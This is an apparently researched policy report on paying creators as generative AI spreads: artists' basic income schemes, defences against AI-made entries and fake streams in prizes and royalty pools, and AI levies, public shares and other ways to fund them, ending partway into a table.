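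By the early 1980s more than 3,000 artists were taking part, and the authorities had collected hundreds of thousands of works. Some hung in public buildings, but many stayed in storage, and the government later gave many of them away or returned them to the artists. Paying per work also favors artists who work quickly over those who spend a year on one painting. Image generators would make this problem much worse, since anyone could produce a year's worth of pictures in an afternoon.

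Norway's book-buying scheme also pays for works directly, but it largely avoids the problem because a publisher has to risk money on a novel before the state buys copies. The Netherlands stopped buying art as income support. From 1999 it offered artists a payment below ordinary welfare for up to four years within a ten-year period, without taking works in exchange. That scheme ended in 2012.

### Who counts as a creator

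A guaranteed income for artists requires a definition of who counts as an artist, and Ireland has tightened its definition since its trial. Applicants to the trial needed two pieces of evidence, one of which could be a website or two rejected grant applications. The trial had a separate stream for workers such as lighting and costume designers.

The successor scheme, which runs from 2026 to 2029, accepts only professional artists, apart from up to 100 recent graduates. Professional artists must provide three proofs of their status, at least two of them from Irish organisations, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application*. Grants, gallery representation, published credits and press reviews all count. Most of these show that a panel, gallery or publisher has already chosen the artist, so eligibility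 for the lottery depends partly on their taste. Receipts for studio rent also count, which helps artists who haven't yet been chosen.

Creatives Rebuild New York, by contrast, asked for no credentials, only a sustained artistic practice and a low income. It gave 2,378 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months, and more than 21,000 people applied. In a follow-up survey, Woronkowicz, Noonan and Malone's *Who Gets Counted as an Artist?* found that over 97% of applicants had done artistic work in the past year and nearly 90% had earned money from it. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a loose definition of an artist needn't draw in many people who aren't artists. The programme also reached people whom American labour statistics don't count as artists because their main job isn't in the arts.

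A permanent scheme is easier to game than a trial because people have time to respond to it. Three years of the Irish payment come to €50,700. If an eligible applicant has a one-in-five chance of winning, qualifying is worth about €10,000 on average, which gives people a good reason to collect the three proofs needed to apply. Sanders and Piggott warn that the payment may also draw more people into the arts and change who receives it, so the trial's results may not hold for a permanent scheme.

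Stricter checks also take time. Applications closed on 12 May in both 2022 and 2026. In 2022 the first payments went out in October. *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that in 2026 only 780 artists had heard by mid-October that they could take part, and about 450 more heard in November. *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people had applied and that the government had selected 1,247 by early December. It won't fill the other places until it has settled the last appeals. The payments are backdated to September, but artists whose money arrives in January still have to cover their autumn rent without it.

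### A lottery, need or merit

A lottery is cheap, officials don't have to judge anyone's art, and the applicants who aren't drawn can serve as a control group. But some of the money goes to people who would have managed well without it. When the Irish government asked the public how to choose recipients, 47% of 17,000 responses favoured economic need, 37.5% merit or track record, and 14% a random draw, according to RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*.

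Paying only the neediest artists can weaken the incentive that sales still provide. If the payment falls by 50 cents for each euro earned, an artist who sells a €1,000 painting gains only €500. New York checked income when people applied, then chose recipients through a lottery that gave vulnerable applicants better odds. This directs money towards need without reducing the payment as artists sell more.

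A weighted draw could also help address the concern of a member of parliament from the west of Ireland, who worries that pure chance could disadvantage rural artists (Flynn, 2026, *Cooney presses Minister on protecting Clare’s creative community*). A government could give each county places in proportion to its eligible applicants and hold a separate draw in each.

Choosing artists by merit gives them a reason to do good work, but a panel then has to choose them, as with arts council grants. Once artists are accepted, they have no further reason to impress the panel.

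### How much and for how long

Ireland paid 2,000 artists €325 a week. The same money would have paid all 8,200 eligible applicants about €79 a week, which would be fairer but might not let anyone leave a second job. RTÉ reports that artists couldn't live on €325 alone, and 44% of respondents to the consultation called it too low. Ireland tried only one amount, so nobody knows which amount would lead to the most new work. It could find out in the next round by paying a second randomly chosen group half as much.

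Recipients of the new scheme are paid for three years and are then ineligible for the next round. The *Irish Times* letter republished by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2025) called instead for a permanent payment to all arts workers. John Baker complains that the "permanent" programme is as temporary for each artist as the trial was. Taking turns does spread the money more widely, because if the draw renewed the same 2,000 people, everyone else would have to wait for one of them to leave.

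Three years of payments is probably enough time to finish a novel but not enough to justify giving up a secure job. A sudden end could push artists back into other work, so the new scheme reduces the payment in stages over the last three months, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*. Recipients must prove each year that they are still practising artists, and officials can remove those who can't and ask for the money back. The yearly check gives artists a reason to keep practising, but not to do more than the minimum.

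### Losing other benefits

An income floor can be worth much less to people who already receive public support. Ireland treats its basic income for artists as earnings from self-employment. A person on Disability Allowance can earn €165 a week before the allowance is reduced. Half of any earnings between €165 and €375 counts as income, and all earnings above €375 count.

A disabled artist with no other earnings therefore loses about €80 of allowance a week and keeps €245 of the €325, before tax. One who earns €150 a week from her art loses about €205 and keeps €120, about half as much. Some people in her position may decide that applying isn't worth the trouble. The simplest remedy is to ignore the payment in means tests, which costs the welfare budget money but helps the artists with the fewest other options.

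In New York, over 70% of participants received no other public assistance, although they were poor enough to qualify for the programme. Creatives Rebuild New York also paid for two-year jobs at $65,000 a year. In the Rockefeller Institute's *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts*, 86% of the artists surveyed said the salary met their basic needs. A job costs more than five times as much per month as the income floor, but the funder can ask for particular work in return.

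### A floor for everybody

Paying everyone would remove the need to define an artist or run a lottery. It would also support people who don't yet know they will write something. Feasta's *Universal Basic Income and a Wellbeing Economy* (2026) proposes a universal basic income for Ireland, a regular, unconditional payment to every person.

Paying each of Ireland's roughly 4.2 million adults €325 a week would take about €70 billion a year, some 2,000 times the cost of the artists' scheme. Part of that would return as tax or replace existing pensions and benefits. About one adult in 500 was an eligible applicant to the artists' trial, so about €2 of every €1,000 paid out would go to people like them. A universal payment would therefore be a very expensive way to get new creative work.

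Most people who propose a universal floor because of AI aim instead to support people whose jobs disappear. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, that AI would shift income from workers to the owners of companies and land. He suggested taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and sharing the proceeds among all American adults. He estimated that each would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, has predicted a "universal high income" without a comparable plan to fund it.

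In January 2026 Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said the country might need some form of basic income for workers in industries that AI wipes out. Paying only those workers would cost far less than paying everyone, but each would have to show that AI caused their loss, which is as hard for them as it is for authors.

A universal income floor also reduces the reward for success if income tax pays for it. Suppose the tax on a bestselling author's extra earnings rises from 40% to 60%. She keeps $40,000 of her next $100,000 instead of $60,000, so she has less reason to write another book, and the floor makes little difference to her. A beginner gains far more from the floor than the higher tax takes away. There would probably be more first novels and fewer books by established authors, though authors who write for pleasure would carry on.

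Voters may not accept the tax. Finland gave a basic income to 2,000 unemployed people in 2017 and 2018, and support for the idea there dropped significantly when people learned how much taxes would have to rise, according to King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help*. The Irish artists' scheme is small enough to avoid that objection. Casey (2026) reports in *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* that the government has set aside €34.4 million for the scheme's first full year, or about €8 per adult.

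## Keeping machine-made entries from absorbing the money

An income floor pays people the same however much they produce, but prizes, grants, licences and levies mostly pay per entry or per use. The designers of those schemes could rely on the effort of making an entry to keep most worthless ones away, but AI has removed much of that effort.

Suppose the fund that pays authors $2.10 per reader could draw on one good book with 20,000 potential readers and nine weak ones with 4,000 each. When every book cost $40,000 to write, the weak ones never appeared because each would have earned only $8,400. If AI cuts the cost of a weak book to $500, all nine appear. Readers get $8,000 of value from each, but the fund's bill rises from $42,000 to $117,600. If the fund has only $42,000, it can pay just 75 cents for each of the 56,000 readers. The good author would then get $15,000, which doesn't cover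 her $40,000 cost, so she doesn't write her book.

Fake readers are a worse problem. If a bot network sells them for a cent each, 20,000 of them cost $200 and earn a book of blank pages $42,000. Even if the fund pays nothing to the cheats it catches, it has to catch more than 99.5% of them to make cheating unprofitable.

### Fake listeners

Music services have both problems, because they divide a finite royalty pool by share of plays. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that each fraudulent payment leaves less for real artists. Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and most of their plays are fake.

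Most fake plays go to other music, though. Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* reports that 8% of all plays on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. AI tracks get at most 3% of plays, so even if 85% of those are fake, they account for only about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points. Some of the rest may be AI tracks that Deezer failed to identify, but a service that banned AI music would probably still have most of its fraud. Services should therefore look for fake listeners before looking for AI music.

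A streaming service could also divide each subscriber's money only among the tracks that subscriber played. Services commonly count a play after 30 seconds, so a fake account that runs all month can log 86,400 plays. At a third of a cent each, those plays take $288 out of a shared pool, though the subscription cost only $10. If the money were divided by subscriber, the account could never take out more than it paid in.

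### Too many entries to judge

In contests, journals and grant programmes, AI entries use up the judges' time. arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

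Conference submissions have grown as fast. *Explaining the New Policies*, published by STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR tripled in a year to 60,000. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the last two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list shows 1,665. That is about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, even if only one member reads each paper. Many of the extra papers may be good, since AI also speeds up real research. The committee is particularly worried about authors who can't explain their own results.

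Grant funders have had similar trouble. NIH said in 2025 that one researcher had sent it more than 40 applications in a single round, and it now accepts at most six a year from each lead researcher.

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, a short-story contest, allows AI. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organisers classed 491 of the 2,107 entries to the latest contest as partly AI-made. One writer produced 101 stories with AI in three weeks for the 2022 contest, and the one that won was mostly the writer's own work.

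### What the defences cost and how they fail

| Defence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Little per entry | Flags some honest people, misses new or heavily edited AI work |
| Watermark or metadata from the AI company | Almost nothing for the funder | Editing or a screenshot can remove it |
| Drafts and dated files | Hours per case | AI can write drafts too, and some people keep none |
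| Declaration | Almost nothing | Dishonest entrants lie |
| Cap per person | Little | Affects only heavy submitters, who can use other people's names |
| Entry fee | Keeps out poor entrants | Rich ones can still send hundreds of entries |
| Refundable deposit | Someone has to decide who loses it | Entrants without spare cash may stay away |
| Recorded talk | Perhaps a day per author | The author may read out a script |
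| Live interview | Hours of judges' time | Too expensive for every entry, and favours confident speakers |

In May 2026 readers accused Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged his story and two other winning ones. The foundation that runs the prize then examined the winners' drafts, notes and dated files and concluded that none had used AI. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that Nazir later won the overall prize, but that the magazine *Granta* stopped publishing the winners.

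The contest had 7,806 entries. If 7,000 were written without AI and a detector wrongly flags 1% of such stories, scanning every entry would cast suspicion on about 70 innocent writers. Scanning only the five regional winners would carry about a 5% chance of flagging an innocent one. Organisers should therefore scan only finalists and treat a flag as a reason to ask for drafts. Kejera adds that detectors are biased against people who write non-standard English, which is a particular problem in a contest for writers from across the Commonwealth.

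AI music is somewhat easier to detect because a few generators produce most of it, and Deezer can train its detector on their output. But Deezer's chief executive says songs made with some AI help are harder to detect, so a planned filter for listeners will not remove them (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter*, 2026). Listeners can't be relied on to identify AI music themselves. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's data show that 57% of people have some in theirs.

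Declarations of AI use work better when someone with a reputation to lose has to sign them. The Caine Prize, for African short stories, put its 2026 winner under review in October because of a score from Pangram, an AI detector. For 2027 it requires an AI declaration from each story's publisher, and the writer's consent before anyone runs a detector, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). But if admitting to AI use costs people money, as it seems to on Kickstarter, fewer will do it.

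On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to submitting two new papers a month. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). They might have risen further without the cap, but it affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. It also applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so co-authors can take turns uploading, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

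Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have, when people using AI can go from a question to a result in days. She also objects to counting rejected papers towards the limit, though this seems sensible because there would otherwise be no penalty for submitting a bad paper. The Decoder reports that arXiv also requires proof that a journal or conference has accepted a paper if it is a review article in computer science. This saves arXiv's moderators time but leaves more work for journals.

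**Fees and deposits.** If a contest offers $20,000 in prizes and gets 7,806 entries, an average entry can expect to win about $2.56, so a $5 entry fee would make it unprofitable to send hundreds of average AI stories. The fee would also put off some writers with little money. A deposit is kinder to them because the organisers can return it to everyone who made a serious attempt, as the Royal Agricultural Society did when it refunded its entry fee for any new invention.

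**Talks.** For each paper submitted to STOC 2027, an author has to record a 20- to 30-minute talk and appear in it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the talks, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching all 1,665 would take about 700 hours, or seven for each committee member, much less than reading the papers. A talk is evidence that the author understands the work, even if AI did most of it. Live questions would be better evidence, since an author can't script the answers in advance.

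### Paying only above a threshold

A funder could ignore how a work was made and pay only if it earns enough. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a site where people want different versions of the same thing, such as pictures of different breeds of dog. A creator can make a picture by hand, at a cost, and choose the breed. Or she can use AI for free and get a random one, usually a common breed. Each picture earns

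V = (1 − s) × (p/q)^α

where s is the site's cut, p is the share of people who want that version, q is the share of pictures that supply it, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly earnings respond to scarcity. If s is 30% and α is a half, a picture earns 1.4 when demand is four times supply, and 0.35 when supply is four times demand.

Without intervention, AI produces too many of the common versions and too few of the rare ones. To correct this, the site offers a fixed bonus for every picture whose ordinary earnings reach a threshold. Someone who draws a scarce breed by hand can count on the bonus, while an AI user gets it only by luck. The ideal rule would compare demand for each version with how readily AI produces it, but making that comparison is as hard as detecting AI. Chaimanowong proves that a suitable threshold achieves the same result without that information.

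In a simulation with a poorly trained AI, the best bonus tested raised the site's profit by about 3%. When the AI was retrained on the site's content over ten rounds, a bonus raised profit in the last round by 14%, because without one the AI's pictures drifted away from what people wanted. These figures are only illustrative, because the simulated site kept 90% of revenue and real ones keep 30% to 45%. When the AI already serves most tastes well, paying no bonus can be best. The result also assumes that AI users can't target scarce versions, which seems doubtful now that AI agents can study a market.

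The model leaves out fake customers, and a sales threshold alone can't stop them. A flat $5,000 top-up for published books fails once AI can produce a book for less than that. If the fund instead pays it only to books with at least $30,000 in sales, which the good book still reaches, a cheat can spend $30,000 on his own book and get $35,000 back, ignoring the shop's cut. But if he forfeits the whole $35,000 when caught, a one-in-seven chance of being caught is enough to deter him. With free copies and payment per reader, the fund had to catch 99.5% of cheats. Payments based on what people spend are therefore much easier to protect than payments based on free use.

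A threshold also shuts out creators with small audiences. Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year. A funder that uses a threshold should have a separate scheme for newcomers.

### Scores that are easy to inflate

Contests have a related problem when entrants can raise their scores through routine work. In a model by Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, each contestant's average score is

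μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

where a is creative effort, θ is ability, b is routine effort and γ is how capable AI is. Ability makes creative effort more productive, and AI makes routine effort more productive. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only the score.

Suppose an hour of creative work adds 6 points for an able contestant and 3 for a weaker one, while an hour of routine work adds 2 for either. With ten hours each, both do only creative work and score 60 and 30. If AI raises the value of a routine hour to 10 points, both switch to routine work and score 100, so judges can no longer tell from the scores who is more able.

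Qiu and colleagues examined nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning contests. More able contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than less able ones but about as many routine ones, and they scored about 4% higher. Because the contests took place before ChatGPT, the results support the prediction that scores work while AI is weak, but they can't show whether scores stop working when AI is strong.

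In the model, giving more of the money to the top entries draws out more creative effort, but it also leaves more contestants with nothing. The model assumes that AI can't do the creative part. In mathematics it now can, so the larger top prizes may go to whoever has the best AI system. Organisers can instead judge something harder to inflate with AI, such as an entrant's answers to questions about the work.

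### Should AI-assisted work be eligible?

The best argument for excluding AI is that some funders want people to practise a craft. A fund meant to keep people writing has no reason to pay for a machine-made novel, however good it is. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, criticises a French prize for such novels on similar grounds.

But the boundary is hard to draw. Yu reports that the 2026 Hoshi grand prize winner apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. Another winner had ChatGPT produce the initial material, then corrected its logic and changed the ending. The organisers classed both stories as AI-assisted. The Caine Prize allows spelling and grammar tools but bars stories translated by AI and AI-written text, even if the writer has reworked that text. The translation rule could exclude someone who writes in Hausa and can't afford a translator.

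STOC lets everyone use AI. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, all authors must be human, take full responsibility for the paper and disclose any substantive use of AI. This seems the better approach for any scheme that pays for results. A funder could adapt it as follows:

1. Every entry names a person who answers for it. The funder checks that person's identity, pays only them, and counts all their pen names towards any cap.
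2. They disclose substantive use of AI and lose nothing by doing so. If they lie, they repay the money and can't apply again for several years.
3. Before a large payment, they answer questions about the work in person or by video call.
4. A detector's score is never enough to disqualify anyone. The entrant sees the evidence and can respond with drafts or notes.
5. The funder holds back payments based on use for a few months while it looks for fake users.
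6. A scheme meant to support human craft says so, and lists the uses of AI that it bars.

People can still cheat by paying others to lend their names, though those others would have to pass the questioning. The rules also allow one person to honestly take responsibility for 500 AI-made books. If real readers pay for those books, there is no reason to refuse them under a scheme that pays for results, but a scheme whose jury has to read every book needs a cap on entries.

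## Financing the schemes and matching them to kinds of work

Fans who support a novelist spend their own money, but grants, income floors and most levies depend on a government to raise the funds. The kind of tax the government chooses affects who ultimately pays, what people cut back on to avoid paying, and whether the money will still be there in five years, which matters to anyone starting a long book.

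### Sources of money

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, summarise what economists usually advise for today's economy. A government should raise most of its money from taxes on earnings and broad taxes on consumption, and tax most goods at the same rate. An extra tax on one product discourages people from buying it even when it is worth more to them than it costs to supply. On this advice, money for novels should come from general taxation, and AI users should pay no extra tax.

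Singling out one product for a charge can be justified when the product harms people other than the buyer. If AI use leads to fewer new works, and other people need those works, then AI is too cheap and a charge can correct its price. Peukert's royalty rests on this argument. Where AI hasn't reduced the supply of useful work, this reason for singling it out doesn't apply.

If AI takes over most paid work, taxes on earnings will bring in much less. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on consumption taxes, and would charge for AI services only when the buyer is the final consumer. A charge on business use distorts how firms organise themselves. If a start-up buys $60 million of access to a model and sells a coding tool built on it for $100 million, a 5% charge on both sales comes to $8 million. An AI company that builds the same tool on its own model and sells it for the same price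 pays only $5 million.

A charge on tokens has the same problem, and a fixed charge per token also becomes a larger percentage of the price as prices fall. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but 50% once the price falls to $1. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that avoids this by taxing the value of the tokens at 2% or AI revenue at 3%, whichever raises more. The rates rise with unemployment, and the money would go to creating jobs, not to creators. The revenue tax also covers some transactions between affiliated companies, which might help with search companies that use their own models.

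**Computing power.** Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on computing equipment as a tax on investment. They would reserve it mainly for a distant future in which autonomous AI systems produce most value and use much of the economy's resources. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* notes that a tax on the computing used to train AI models raises less revenue as training becomes more efficient.

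A tax on unusually high profits would distort less, but there is little profit to tax yet. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, or about $8 billion without $72.4 billion in non-cash accounting charges.

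**Shares.** A government could instead take shares in AI companies. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) proposes a compulsory tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 95 shares would issue 5 more to a public fund, and its existing owners would bear the cost because their shares would be a smaller part of the company. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion. A 5% stake in both would be worth about $130 billion, and spending 4% of that a year would provide about $5.3 billion. Korinek and Lockwood favor public stakes because they pay more if AI does well, but investors who expect the government to take more shares later will invest less.

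| Source | Main distortion | Who finally pays | How a later government can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | People work and buy slightly less | All taxpayers | Spend less in the next budget |
| Charge on AI revenue | Favours companies that own their models | Mostly AI users, or investors while companies hold prices down | Repeal it or divert the money |
| Charge on tokens | The same, and a fixed rate hits cheap models hardest | Mostly AI users | Repeal it or divert the money |
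| Charge on computing power | Less investment, or investment abroad | Data-centre owners, then their customers | Repeal it, perhaps under threat of relocation |
| Public shareholdings | Less investment if owners expect another tax | Existing shareholders | Sell the shares or spend the income elsewhere |

A tax on AI use also has to cover foreign companies, since many countries buy AI from American or Chinese ones. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports an objection by Palmer Luckey, an American defence entrepreneur, that such a tax mostly makes foreign models more attractive. A government can avoid this by taxing according to where the customer lives, as it does with sales taxes. However, it can't easily tax people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

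Earmarking money for creators does not guarantee that they will receive it. In 2007 the British government diverted £675 million of National Lottery money from the arts, sport, heritage and charities to the London Olympics. Alaska's constitution protects the state's oil fund but not the dividend paid from it, and the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 payment. A levy that goes straight to collecting societies is harder to divert, because creators have a legal claim to the money and can sue.

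### What a charge on AI would raise

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). At that rate, their combined revenue would be about $108 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market.

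No one publishes a total for creators' copyright income. The nearest figure is the amount collecting societies gather worldwide, which was about €15.5 billion (roughly $17 billion) in 2025 (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). About nine-tenths of it comes from music. A broader measure adds recorded-music revenue, which was $31.7 billion in 2025 (Beach, 2026, *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan*), although record companies keep much of that. Together they come to about $49 billion, which still leaves out most income from books, films and journalism.

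| Worldwide charge | Raises a year | Share of collecting societies' $17 billion | Share of the $49 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.1 billion | 6% | 2% |
| 5% on OpenAI and Anthropic | $5.4 billion | 32% | 11% |
| 1% on the whole market | $2 billion | 12% | 4% |
| 5% on the whole market | $10 billion | 59% | 20% |

Levies on copying devices worldwide raised €1.06 billion for creators in 2024, according to OPI's *New Private Copying Global Study*. A 1% charge on two companies would raise about as much.

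These sums could be far off. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, compared with about $70 billion in earlier reports. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently, and the $200 billion may count some money twice, once when a start-up buys access to a model and again when it sells its own product. The table also assumes that every country charges and that customers don't cut back.

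Exempting businesses would affect revenue the most. If businesses account for 70% of sales, a 5% charge on the two companies raises $1.6 billion instead of $5.4 billion. That $1.6 billion is about 10% of what collecting societies gather. A government that follows Korinek and Lockwood's advice to exempt businesses therefore gives up most of the revenue, and might do better to use general taxation.

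A fund only has to replace the copyright income that AI takes away. If CISAC's forecast of a 24% loss by 2028 applied to the whole $17 billion, creators would lose about $4 billion a year. A 5% charge on the two companies would cover that, and a 1% charge would cover about a quarter. AI revenue is erratic, though. OpenAI's grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter but was flat from September to November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A fund should promise a fixed amount each year and save the surplus from good years, so that creators can plan.

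### Local news

Local reporting has a strong case for public money, partly because it benefits people who never read it. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Gao, Lee and Murphy found that after an American newspaper closed, local governments in its area paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow. Lenders seem to have seen more risk when nobody was watching the officials.

The most direct subsidy pays for a particular job. Since 2018 the BBC has funded up to 165 reporters who cover councils and other public bodies. Local news companies employ them, and all the partner outlets can use their stories. The whole partnership costs up to £8 million a year, or about £48,000 per reporter. Most of the contracts went to three large publishers, some of which might have covered a few of the councils anyway. Even if a third of the posts replaced existing ones, each additional reporter would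 cost only about £73,000.

A tax credit lets publishers decide whom to hire, which protects them from a government that dislikes their coverage. Canada introduced one for newsroom wages in 2019 and later raised it to as much as C$29,750 per journalist. It covers existing journalists as well as new ones. Suppose a group of publishers employs 100 journalists and hires 10 more because of the credit. The government pays the full credit for all 110, so each extra journalist costs it about C$327,000. Canadian newspapers kept closing after 2019, though more might have closed without the credit.

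Governments have also made platforms pay. Under the threat of Australia's 2021 bargaining law, Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers reportedly worth over A$200 million a year. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it wouldn't renew its deals. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found a year later that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms, and that almost a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media.

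Meta could avoid paying for news by dropping it, and an AI company could do the same if it owed money only for the articles its chatbot used. A charge on all the company's revenue would prevent this, and the money could pay for named posts like the BBC's. Tax credits or matched subscriptions suit investigations better, because funders can't list in advance the scandals they want reporters to find.

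### Open-source software and reference works

Anyone can use and change open-source software for free. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that writing the most widely used programs once would cost about $4 billion, but that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion if each had to write or buy its own. Little of that value reaches the people who maintain the software. When researchers found a serious flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, the program encrypted much of the web's traffic but received about $2,000 a year in donations.

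AI can write most of the code, but somebody still has to decide which changes are safe to accept, and AI can cut off the income that pays for this work. Tailwind, a free tool for designing websites, earns money by selling extras to people who visit its online manual. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said the tool was more popular than ever, but visits to the manual had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. He laid off three of his four engineers. Coding assistants had apparently learned the manual well enough that programmers no longer needed to open it.

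Public maintenance funds can fill this gap. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, started in 2022, pays maintainers of widely used software to fix and update it. Its 2024 budget was about €17 million, and a 1% charge on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise roughly 60 times as much. The fund pays for agreed work on chosen projects, which is safer than paying for each fix or bug report. The curl project, which maintains a program that moves data between computers, used to pay people who reported security flaws, but stopped in January 2026 after AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws overwhelmed its few maintainers.

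Publishers of reference works can also charge AI companies for access. Wikipedia's text is free to copy, so the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, sells a fast, reliable data feed rather than permission to use the text. By early 2026 its customers included Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The feed brought in roughly $8 million in 2024–25, a few percent of the foundation's income. That money pays for servers and staff, but not for Wikipedia's writers, who remain volunteers.

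Selling volunteers' work can drive them away. After Stack Overflow agreed in 2024 to supply its answers to OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest, and the site suspended several of those users. A reference site that sells its content should probably spend the money on things its volunteers want, such as better editing tools, and let them help decide how to spend it.

### Drug development

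AI has sped up finding drugs much more than testing them. Insilico Medicine, which uses generative AI, says it took 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to naming rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company announced in September 2026, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, that the drug had entered Phase 3, the large trials that regulators require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would bring the total time spent on testing to about nine years.

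In the first section's example, a compound costs $10 million to find and $90 million to test. If one compound in ten succeeds, each approved drug costs $1 billion. Finding compounds for free would cut that cost by only a tenth, while doubling the success rate would cut it in half. So AI would have to get much better at picking compounds that work in patients before companies could do without a large reward.

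Exclusivity does less harm with drugs than with books. Insurers or public health services often pay most of a drug's price, so fewer patients go without it because of the price, though many people in poor countries or without insurance still do. A prize or a public purchase could also pay for trials, but a government would have to commit enormous sums years in advance.

Patents fit AI-found drugs less well, because a compound that a machine invented may not qualify, and because the 20-year patent term starts long before approval. A company that applies for a patent ten years before approval loses half the term, although American law can restore up to five years.

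Regulators can grant another kind of exclusivity that avoids both problems. In the United States, for five years after a new chemical drug is approved, a rival generally can't rely on the original company's trial data to get a copy approved. If the drug treats a rare disease, such as the one rentosertib treats, regulators won't approve the same drug from another company for that disease for seven years. Both periods start at approval, regardless of who or what invented the compound. Lawmakers worried about AI inventions could lengthen these periods instead of rewriting patent law, though patients would face high prices for longer.

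Exclusivity still fails as an incentive when a drug is useful but sells little. Doctors should save new antibiotics for infections that resist the older ones, so a company that depends on sales earns very little from a good one. Since 2022 England's health service has paid up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much it uses.

### Combining schemes

Few creators will live on one scheme, so a funder has to check how each payment affects the others. An income floor works well with prizes, which give the people receiving the floor a reason to finish something good. But if the floor shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a novelist who wins a $40,000 prize loses her whole $18,000 floor, so the funder should leave prizes out of the means test.

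A levy can fund grants or top-ups instead of royalties, since much of the royalty money would go to well-known writers for books they have already written. A levy that raises $100 million could pay 20,000 authors $5,000 each for a new book that passes a sales threshold, which is enough to get the good book described in earlier sections written. Established authors would object that AI companies are using their old books and paying someone else. A compromise might be to reserve part of the levy as compensation for past works and judge only the rest by how much new work it produces.

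Each funder should also ask what the others are paying for the same work and cover only the gap, so that the public doesn't pay for it twice.

### Testing a mix

A funder can test whether two schemes work better together by randomly assigning artists to four groups. Suppose 2,000 eligible artists apply for a two-year trial, and the funder assigns 500 to each group. The first group gets only a small fee for answering surveys. The second gets an income floor of $10,000 a year, the third gets $4,000 for each finished work that passes a sales threshold, and the fourth gets both.

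| Group | Works in two years | Extra works | Cost | Cost per extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 500 | | | |
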